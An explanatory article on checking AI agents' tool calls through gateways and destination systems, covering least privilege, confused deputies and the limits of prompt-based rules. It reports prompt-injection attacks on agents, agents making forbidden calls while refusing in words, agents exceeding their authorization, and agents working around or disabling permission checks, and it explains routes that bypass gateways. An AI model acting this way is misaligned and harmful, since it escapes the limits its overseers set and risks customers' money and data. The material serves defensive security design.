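# Complete mediation of AI agents' tool calls: how gateways and destination systems limit operations, fields, destinations and credentials

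## What complete mediation means and how a tool call takes effect

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as tools for looking up an order or sending an email. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model. Complete mediation is a decades-old principle of computer security under which a system checks that every access to every object is authorized. For agents, it means that components outside the model's control check each tool call before it has any effect. These components can be in a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that may change, hold or refuse a call. They can also be in the destination system, which is the database, application or service where the call takes effect.

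For example, an online shop might use an agent for customer support. A customer reports that a parcel worth £60 was lost, and the shop files the report as ticket 4182. To settle it, the agent may do only three things: read the ticket and the related order, refund up to £60 to the card used for the order, and reply to that customer.

### The path of one tool call

The agent software first sends the model a prompt and a description of each tool: its name, a plain-language explanation, and a schema that lists its arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. The model therefore receives each tool as text in its prompt.

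The model next writes its call. For ticket 4182, the output might name a tool called `refund_order` and give the order number 9127 and the amount 60. No money has moved at this point, because the "model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The agent software has to parse the output first. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format in which the model's response contains a block with an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. The agent software extracts these and runs the code its programmers have tied to that name.

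Where the shop has a gateway, that code does not contact the payment system. It sends the request to the gateway, which forwards it with a credential, a secret that shows the next service whose authority stands behind the request. One common format for such requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client on the agent's side lists and calls them. In the version of the protocol dated 28 July 2026, the refund would look roughly like this, without the metadata that describes the client:

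```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund_order",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "9127", "amount_gbp": 60}}}
```

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat information from the request body. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires them so that gateways can route requests by operation without reading the body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree. This also matters for security, because otherwise a gateway could approve `read_order` from the header while the server executed `refund_order` from the body.

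The `Authorization` line carries an access token. Programs usually obtain such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets the owner of some data give a program access to it without handing over a password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), an early draft, defines the access token as a credential representing "a specific set of access attributes such as scope and lifetime". An authorization server issues the token with the owner's approval, and the program presents it to the service that holds the data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the token with every HTTP request and the server to confirm that the token is meant only for that server. But authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to connections over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment instead. An agent's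 use of MCP therefore does not show that anything checks its calls.

The call takes effect only when the payment system executes the refund. A refusal at any earlier point would have prevented the refund. The payment system then returns a result, perhaps a line confirming the £60, to the agent software, which adds it to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model responds without calling a tool or the loop stops for some other reason.

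| Step | Carried out by | What the model can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the call | Model | Everything: the tool, each argument, the number and order of calls |
| Parsing it | Agent software | The values in the call, but not the code behind a tool's name |
| Checking and forwarding it | Gateway | The values under examination, but not the rules or the credential |
| Executing it | Destination system | The arguments that get through |
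| Returning the result | Destination system, gateway, agent software | Nothing directly, though the result shapes the model's next call |

The third row holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the gateway's internals. An agent with a command shell on the gateway's machine might edit the rules or read the credential. The first row can shrink. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already knows. In its example, the code supplies the order number to a `submit_refund` tool. OpenAI offers this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also removes one value that the model could get wrong.

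Anthropic runs web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the customer's application receives any record of it. A gateway in the shop's network never handles these calls. The application has to enable such tools in its request, so the shop can prevent the calls by leaving the tools off, but someone has to know that these calls bypass the gateway.

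### The principle and what follows from it

The standard definition of complete mediation comes from a 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, in which Saltzer and Schroeder list it as the third of eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They call it the primary underpinning of a protection system when designers apply it systematically, and draw three consequences from it.

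Complete mediation requires checks during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Suppose a shop's gateway crashes after forwarding a refund but before recording the answer. On restart, it may send the refund again from a queue, and if the restart routine skips the check, the shop has a second, unchecked route to the customer's card. A repair script that an engineer runs from an administrator's account is another unchecked route.

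Complete mediation also requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. This takes some work with agents because a request passes through many parties. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says an MCP deployment can include a user, a host application, one or more clients, servers and authorization servers, and the databases and services behind them. If the payment system can identify only the gateway as the caller, it cannot distinguish a refund for ticket 4182 from a refund for any other ticket. Each request must therefore include the task's identity in a form that the model cannot write itself.

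The last consequence, according to Saltzer and Schroeder, is that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by storing the result of a check, because a change in authority makes the stored result wrong until the system updates it. The 2026 version of MCP helps a little here. It abolished the protocol's sessions, so each request is self-contained and carries its own credential. A server can no longer keep an earlier result in a session, though it may still keep one in a cache.

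Two more of the eight principles apply directly to agents. The first, fail-safe defaults, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, and engineers now usually call it default deny. They argue that mistakes are easier to notice under this rule. If the shop forgets to permit refunds, the agent cannot settle ticket 4182 and the support staff will notice the same day. If the shop instead permits everything except a list of forbidden operations, and forgets to list bulk export of customer records, nothing goes wrong in ordinary use, so nobody notices the gap until someone exploits it.

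Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, though it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The principle is harder to apply to agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a user typically specifies a goal and the agent picks the operations, and that different routes to the same goal may need different permissions. Nobody can then list the smallest set in advance. The shop can list every operation that ticket 4182 needs because the job is narrow. An agent with the task of "sorting out our late deliveries" would be harder to confine.

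Zhou and Zhang also see complete mediation as difficult because a single action by an agent may trigger effects across several tools, other agents and outside services. For example, a refund might cause the payment provider to email a receipt, and the check on the refund would also have to cover the email.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design carefully. That approach seems right for agents too. An organization may have good reasons to leave a harmless call unchecked, but it ought to know that it has done so.

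### The reference monitor

Three years before Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, a study for the United States Air Force described a kind of component that could provide complete mediation. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared a malicious user who already had legitimate access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that an expert panel, chaired by the same Glaser, proposed a reference monitor, which enforces the authorized relationships between subjects (users and programs) and objects (data, programs and devices). Anderson pictures those relationships as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the allowed kinds of access in each cell. In the shop's matrix, the row for the agent on ticket 4182 would have entries in a handful of columns and blanks in thousands of others, and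 under default deny the monitor would refuse access wherever there was a blank.

Anderson distinguishes the concept from the hardware and software that implement it, which he calls the reference validation mechanism. Common usage now gives both the same name. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
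3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson's example of failure is the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, which broke the second requirement. The operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely, and testers had already penetrated it several times.

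A modern gateway can fail in the same ways. If the agent software holds a password for the payment system, it can issue refunds without going through the gateway. If the gateway has grown into a large product with plug-ins for every department, its owners may no longer be able to work out what it permits.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study, Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) adds that when an operating system acts for a user, it must be held to the references that user may make. A gateway is in the same position. It has credentials for the whole shop, and if it uses them for an agent without applying that agent's limits, it becomes a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of a party that lacks it.

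### Authentication, authorization and input validation

Anderson's reference monitor relies on the assumption that the system has positively identified its users at all times, which Anderson treats as a separate task. That task is authentication, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. In their glossary, to authorize is to grant a principal access to certain information, and a principal is the entity that receives such grants and is accountable for their use. In current usage, authorization also includes checking whether a principal has been granted access. Input validation is separate from checking who is calling or what the caller may do. It checks whether the request has the right form, such as a number where the schema calls for one or a date that exists.

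A call can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. If the agent asks for a refund of "sixty" where the schema requires a number, the request fails validation. A well-formed refund request without a valid token fails authentication. A well-formed request for a £600 refund with a valid token passes both tests, and only authorization can stop it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separately requires servers to validate all tool inputs and to implement proper access controls. MCP also uses different error codes for authentication and authorization failures, though the names are confusing. Status 401 is officially called "Unauthorized" but means that the token is missing or invalid, while 403, "Forbidden", means that the token is valid but the permission is insufficient.

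Programmers can easily mistake validation for authorization, because validation takes almost no work. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls adhere to the tool's schema, but another customer's order number fits the schema as well as 9127 does. A maximum of 60 in the refund schema would stop the £600 refund, but the same tool has to serve the next customer, whose parcel may have been worth £15 or £200. The limit depends on the ticket, and a fixed schema would apply the same limit to all of them.

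Zhou and Zhang also warn that the availability of a tool shows what an agent can invoke, while authorization governs what it is allowed to do. Giving the shop's agent a `refund_order` tool does not by itself authorize this refund.

### Access control lists and capabilities

A system can record authority by object or by principal. An access control list, which corresponds to a column of Anderson's matrix, belongs to an object and names the principals that may use it. The list for order 9127 would give the agent on support ticket 4182 permission to read the order. A capability, which corresponds to an entry in a row, belongs to a principal. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket (like a theatre ticket) that the holder presents to prove it may use the object named on the ticket.

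Lists and capabilities need different precautions. A list works only if the system can reliably identify who is asking. A capability doesn't require that identification, but it works for anyone who gets hold of it, so the system has to prevent guessing and copying. OAuth access tokens usually resemble capabilities in this respect. The word `Bearer` in the request above means that possessing the token is enough to use it.

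Agents make it easy to confuse a capability with a name. Since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions, a server that needs to connect one call with the next returns an identifier, such as the number of a shopping basket, and the model repeats it as an argument later. The model can just as easily write a different number. The MCP tools specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authority over the basket on every call. A server that does not authenticate callers can rely only on possession of the identifier, so the specification recommends making it hard to guess and having it expire. The number of order 9127 is also a name in this sense, and knowing it should not give anyone access to the order.

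### The limits on ticket 4182

The principal in the example is the support agent working on ticket 4182, rather than the support agent in general, because the shop may run the same model on a hundred tickets at once and each run needs its own permissions. The customer is also a principal, with authority to write to the ticket and read the reply. Only the shop grants authority over refunds, and nothing the customer writes can extend that authority.

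| Resource | Operation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 4182 | Read | This ticket only |
| Order 9127 | Read | Only as the order behind the ticket |
| The payment for order 9127 | Refund | At most £60 in total, to the card that paid |
| The customer's email address on the ticket | Reply | No other recipient |

The agent's access token covers these operations and expires at the end of the day.

Four requests must fail whatever text the model produces. The check must reject them whether the model makes them because it misread the ticket or because of prompt injection, in which text in the material it reads gets it to act as if it had been instructed.

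The agent submits a £600 refund request. The check compares the amount with the £60 limit, which it must read from the shop's own records because the model could set any limit passed as an argument in the call.

The agent asks to read another customer's order. The order exists, its number is valid and the agent has a tool for reading orders, so the reason for refusal must be that the order isn't linked to ticket 4182.

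When the agent asks to email a stranger, the check compares the recipient with the address the shop recorded on the ticket when the customer wrote in. An address in the text of the complaint does not count, even if the complaint asks for a reply there.

Suppose the agent, or anyone who has copied its token, presents the token again the next day. The service must refuse the request because the token has expired, even if the request is identical to one that succeeded the previous afternoon.

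## Why instructions in a prompt are not an authorization control

The easiest way to set the limits on ticket 4182 would be to write them into the agent's prompt: refund at most £60, refund only to the card used for the payment, and email only this customer. The agent would comply most of the time. The argument against relying on these instructions has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An authorization control must give a decision that the requester cannot alter.
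2. A prompt is input to the requester. The model reads it and then writes the tool call.
3. The model reads the operator's rules and untrusted text, such as the customer's complaint, in one stream, and nothing enforces a boundary between them.
4. A prompt can therefore change how often the model makes a forbidden request, but it cannot make that request fail.

The decision must be unalterable because Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. A gateway that compares the £600 requested with the £60 allowed gets the same result however the agent words its request. Gateways do have bugs, which can alter decisions and make the requirement seem too strict, but an engineer who finds a bug in the comparison can fix it for every later call. A rule in a prompt produces no separate decision that anyone could fix. If the model requests £600, the rule has already failed, and only another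 component can stop the refund.

Model providers separate the operator's system message from the user's messages and train their models to give the operator priority, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on tests of this ordering. That is a very good result, but it measures how the model responds to its input. The system message still takes effect only through the model's response, so the case for treating it as more than input depends mostly on how far a model can keep rules and untrusted text apart.

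### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even if nobody has tampered with it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

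Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and no way to specify which one a given operation should use. Making it reject the name BILL would not have helped much, because the SYSX directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reasons to write there. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, with the user giving the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

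The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's authority to look up orders and issue refunds, and it reads text that a customer wrote. If the customer's complaint mentions another person's order number and the agent looks it up, the customer has used the shop's authority just by supplying that number.

### The NCSC's position

Hardy's compiler was repairable because separate pieces of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, and an engineer could attach the right authority to each. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that language models may never be repairable in this sense. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.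 Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as one. Language models have no equivalent protection because they predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

Developers try to make models distinguish instructions from data by training them to prioritise instructions, by marking which text is data, or by scanning for attacks. David C expects these methods to reduce the risk without removing it, and so describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do whatever the model has read. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may not suit a language model.

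David C also suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. With enforced limits on ticket 4182, a customer in that position could read their own ticket and order, refund £60 to their own card and send themselves an email. The shop might lose £60 to a false claim, as it might with human staff. If the limits existed only in the prompt, the same customer could use the refund tool on any order in the shop.

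David C quotes a stricter rule from an online discussion, that a model should drop to the privileges of whichever party's text it is processing. Taken literally, this would stop the agent from issuing the refund, because customers can't issue refunds to themselves. The shop compromises by letting the agent keep one privilege that the customer lacks, but fixing the payee and the maximum amount in advance.

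Nothing about the way models predict tokens guarantees that they will separate the two kinds of text. That doesn't rule out training them to do so reliably. How well they do it in practice has to be tested.

### How often attacks succeed

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, machine learning and a contest with more than 500 participants, and most of the defences then failed over 90% of the time.

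Two of the injection defences that Nasr and colleagues tested worked purely through the prompt. One marked the trusted text and told the model to attend to it, while the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training the model to resist injection did no better, with success rates of 2% for known attacks and 96% for adapted ones. The attackers had generous computing budgets, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, but they show that a low success rate for known attacks is little evidence of how well a defence will resist attacks designed for it.

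Models have improved a lot since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. On a benchmark built from similar competitions, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted injected instructions in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, contains successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

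Anthropic also publishes a much harder test. The security company Gray Swan optimized an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 56.87% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 38 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Every success came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards had diverted about 64% of the requests. A shop could therefore test its prompt on one model and have its requests diverted to another, whereas a £60 limit in a gateway applies whichever model writes the call.

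In a real-world test that closely resembles the shop, OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it against an AI-run vending machine in its own office. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the attacker got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at that price and cancel another customer's order. A check that the requester owned the order would have stopped the cancellation without needing to recognize the attack.

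### Refusing in words while calling the tool

A model may say that it won't do something and do it anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models requests for forbidden actions, many disguised with known jailbreak techniques, and simulated tools that could carry the actions out. They compared three prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and one that encouraged tool use.

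| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call. The safety prompt helped every model, some of them greatly, but none reached 100%. Even with that prompt, the six models attempted a forbidden call in a total of 219 runs that ended in a refusal. Much of the variation also came from how often a model used tools at all. DeepSeek, for example, oddly improved under encouragement, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind.

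The same experiment tested enforcement outside the model. Unlike changing the prompt, blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted them, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. But under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the leakage of personal data into answers for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. In one run, Claude identified the request as a manipulation attempt in its reasoning and resolved not to bypass security, but then concluded that it could use the tools and leave the question of permission to their access controls. It tried to read four production credentials. Enforcement was on and blocked the calls, but Cartagena and Teixeira note that the calls would have succeeded without it.

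Studies of smaller, openly available models support the same conclusion. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that five such models refused in chat led to unsafe calls once the models had tools. A safety prompt cut this divergence from 25% to 3% for one model but only from 25% to 23% for another. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, with evidence that models with tools still recognize harmful requests but refuse them less reliably. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. These rates probably don't apply to the best current models, but anyone auditing an agent should check its calls as well as what it wrote to the customer.

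### Exceeding the task without an attacker

The evidence so far involves someone trying to make the agent misbehave. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent can also exceed its job without malice or disobedience. In their example, an agent assigned to summarize issues from one engineering project has a credential that can read many projects. Reading a second project might seem like a sensible way to get context, and the credential permits it, but the assignment doesn't include it.

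Something similar could easily happen on ticket 4182. If the refund fails because the customer's card has expired, the agent might look for another way to return the money and find a bank account number in the complaint. It might also read the customer's other orders to check for frequent reports of lost parcels. Both steps serve the goal, and a prompt that emphasizes settling tickets quickly could make them more likely.

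OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorization by giving them difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. These figures come from one evaluation. Anthropic found rare cases in its internal use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The model worked around broken permission checks and, very rarely, launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. It did this to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Permission checks need to be out of the agent's reach, because checks it can switch off are little better than instructions.

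### What a 1% failure rate means

Suppose 1% of attempts to make the agent issue a forbidden refund succeed. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict another, and that each has the same 1% chance of success. Real attempts often violate both assumptions. At one extreme, the attack might always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen scenario would then have a 1% chance of any success, the same as a single attempt. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns of a related problem, that a large collection of recorded attacks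 may be one attack repeated many times.

The published figures lie between these cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. Ten independent attempts per scenario at the same overall rate would be expected to succeed at least once in about 26 scenarios. Weaknesses therefore seem to cluster in particular situations.

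This doesn't help the shop much. If the average success rate is 1%, the average number of successes in 100 attempts is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. An attacker can raise that rate by learning from each failure, and can keep filing any kind of ticket that tends to work. A gateway that compares each refund with the limit refuses every £600 request because the amount is over the limit, however many times the attacker tries.

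### Better models, model judges and human staff

Newer models clearly obey instructions better, but that does not make a prompt an authorization control. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result depended on additional safeguards around the model. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Where a mistake would do little harm and few people would bother to attack, a shop might reasonably accept a rate like Fable 5.1's, but it would be accepting a risk rather than applying a control. There is hardly any reason to accept that risk for a refund limit, because code can easily compare the requested amount with the limit.

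Another suggestion is to have a second model judge each call. Anthropic's auto mode, the source of those additional safeguards, works partly like this. One component scans incoming material for injected instructions, and another blocks calls that look dangerous. Such a judge runs outside the agent, and the software can invoke it on every call. But its verdict depends on text that the agent or an attacker wrote, so the requester can change the decision by finding the right words. It is also far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required. Nasr and colleagues tested four attack detectors and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which auto mode stopped every attack, followed by a researcher's small targeted test in which attacks succeeded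 60 to 80% of the time.

Adding layers helps. In Gray Swan's harder coding test, the scanner reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But with 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the scanner. Anthropic notes that an attack on auto mode has to defeat both layers. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated, but the same misleading text may get past both.

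A judge is most useful for rules that nobody can write exactly, such as not promising customers more than the shop has agreed to. It should run after the exact checks and be able to refuse or hold a call, but never to permit one that those checks refused. Its mistakes can then inconvenience customers but can't widen the agent's authority.

Shops trust employees to follow many written rules without enforcing each one in software. But a shop that cares about large refunds usually makes its payment system require a manager's approval as well, because staff make mistakes and fraudsters deceive them. An employee also has a job to lose and can notice that a request is odd. Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent with a person's credential gets that person's access but not their habits in using it. A fraudster has to persuade employees one at a time, whereas Anthropic observes that one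 malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. These differences are a reason to enforce more limits on agents than on staff.

### What prompts are good for

A prompt is the right place for guidance on choosing among permitted actions. The shop's checks allow a £60 refund, but they can't determine whether a refund is appropriate, how to apologize or when to ask the customer for more information. The agent is authorized to make any of these choices, so if it chooses poorly, the shop loses some goodwill or at most £60.

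Telling the agent about limits that the gateway enforces is also useful. An agent that knows about the £60 limit will waste fewer calls and is less likely to promise the customer something that the payment system will refuse. With fewer honest mistakes, the remaining refusals are more likely to indicate an attack. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine their attacks, and the early failures can reveal what they are doing.

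### Written rules compiled into code

The distinction between prompts and controls is less obvious when software translates a written rule into code. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes authorization through prompts alone as insufficient. Yet the gateway it recommends accepts policies that a tool has generated from natural language. The shop could use the same sentence, "refund no more than the value of the lost parcel", in a prompt or as the source of a policy.

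The policy is a control because the gateway evaluates it on every call and refuses the calls it doesn't permit. AWS's gateway also has a log-only mode that evaluates the same policy and records the result without blocking anything. Operators can use this mode to test a policy on real traffic, but until someone switches it to enforcement, a £600 refund that the policy forbids still goes through and is only logged.

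If a model translates the rule into a policy before the agent starts work, a person can review the policy, and nothing in a customer's complaint can change it afterwards. If the model instead generates a new policy for each ticket after reading the complaint, the customer's text can influence the policy, just as it can influence an agent following instructions in a prompt. Even a careful translation may be wrong. For example, it might limit each refund to £60 without limiting the total, so the gateway would reliably permit ten refunds of £60.

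## Whether to check at the gateway, the destination system or both

The shop can compare the refund amount with the £60 limit in the gateway, in the payment system or in both. The choice matters because each has information that the other lacks, and because some requests never pass through the gateway.

### What information each place has

The gateway can establish which agent is calling and for which ticket, and it has the proposed arguments (order 9127 and £60). The destination system often has much less information. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, point out that the systems behind an MCP server authenticate only that server, so they cannot tell which agent started a request or why. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes running into this problem in *MCP Gateway*. When it tested a central gateway, a tool server that worked on a local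 machine failed through the gateway because the receiving service identified the caller as the tool server's own account instead of the engineer.

The payment system has the current state of the payment. Suppose a member of staff has already refunded £20 of the £60 by phone, leaving £40. The gateway could look up the balance, but another refund might go through between the lookup and the agent's refund. The payment system can check the balance and record the new refund in one transaction, so no other refund can go through in between. It also receives the refund requests that don't go through the gateway, including those from the staff dashboard, the nightly scripts and any agent that bypasses the gateway.

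### Decision points and enforcement points

A policy decision point evaluates the policy and returns permit or deny, and a policy enforcement point intercepts the request and applies that decision. One component can do both jobs, or a gateway and a payment system can each act as an enforcement point and query the same decision service.

AuthZEN, a standard finalized in January 2026, specifies that an authorization request contains a subject, an action, a resource and context. *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026), a post for the authorization vendor Cerbos, describes a draft extension for MCP that puts the person in the subject and the agent in the context. For ticket 4182, the question might be whether a support clerk, acting through the ticket's agent, may refund £60 on order 9127.

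AuthZEN does not specify where enforcement happens, and Baran compares two arrangements. In one, the gateway sends the request's details to a decision service, then forwards or refuses the call. In the other, code inside a proxy can also rewrite the request, for example by removing forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it.

A model that never receives `refund_order` in its tool list is unlikely to plan around it or waste turns on calls that will fail. But removing a tool from the list doesn't block calls to it, because MCP uses separate requests for listing tools and calling them. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this mistake in a tool server for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run applications across groups of machines. The server had three settings, documented as access controls, for restricting an agent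 to read-only or non-destructive tools. Before version 3.6.0, they only shortened the list. Any client could still call a deletion tool by name, and the names were public because the project is open source.

### When a gateway mediates completely

A gateway provides complete mediation only under four conditions:

1. The agent has no other route to the destination system.
2. The credentials for that system are where the agent cannot read them.
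3. The agent's identity reaches the gateway outside the arguments, through something the agent cannot write.
4. If the check itself fails, the call fails too.

The first condition is easy to break without attacking the gateway. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent programs to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action through the built-in tools without going through the gateway. *CONTINUITY* (2026) reproduced the same failure in a simulation. When a direct alternative path was open, the forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the normal path worked correctly.

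Kodathala offers three remedies: a conformance checker that looks for overlapping tools somebody forgot to disable, a locked-down deployment that restricts the agent's outbound connections, and a credential broker that holds the secrets and releases them only for authorized calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) similarly combines a gateway with a network rule that lets agents connect only to named domains.

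It is also hard to be sure that the count includes every route. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts the gateway in an operating system's kernel, first claimed to mediate all 123 paths from agents to the system, but withdrew the claim after an automated count found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. That system was purpose-built, so an organization with fifteen years of accumulated software should expect to have missed some routes too.

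Keeping credentials away from the agent gives some protection against undiscovered routes around the gateway. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the usual alternative, in which teams copy keys into each agent's configuration on every laptop. The open-source gateway it reviews, from Tuskira, checks the call first, then takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing call. An agent that reached the payment system by another route would have no credential to authenticate with.

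Tuskira's gateway also illustrates the condition on identity. It uses a profile to decide which tools an agent may use, and operators can tie each access key to one profile. If they don't, the caller names its own profile in a request header, so the agent on ticket 4182 could present itself as the finance department's agent and get that agent's tools.

Kodathala's gateway identifies users by signature. Each user has a secret key and uses it to sign every message, along with a timestamp and a single-use number. The gateway ties the session to that user, and each tool call must refer to the latest verified message. Claiming to be the owner in the text of a message therefore has no effect. Kodathala applied the design to nine incidents from a study of live agents and found that it would block all nine, compared with four for a policy that checked arguments without binding identity. He was evaluating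 his own system, but one would expect binding identity to help, since the same arguments can be allowed from one caller and forbidden from another.

Binding identity would not stop every attack on ticket 4182. If a clerk assigns the ticket to the agent and the customer's complaint contains an injected instruction, the resulting call still carries the clerk's real identity. Only the limits on that call can stop it, as Kodathala acknowledges.

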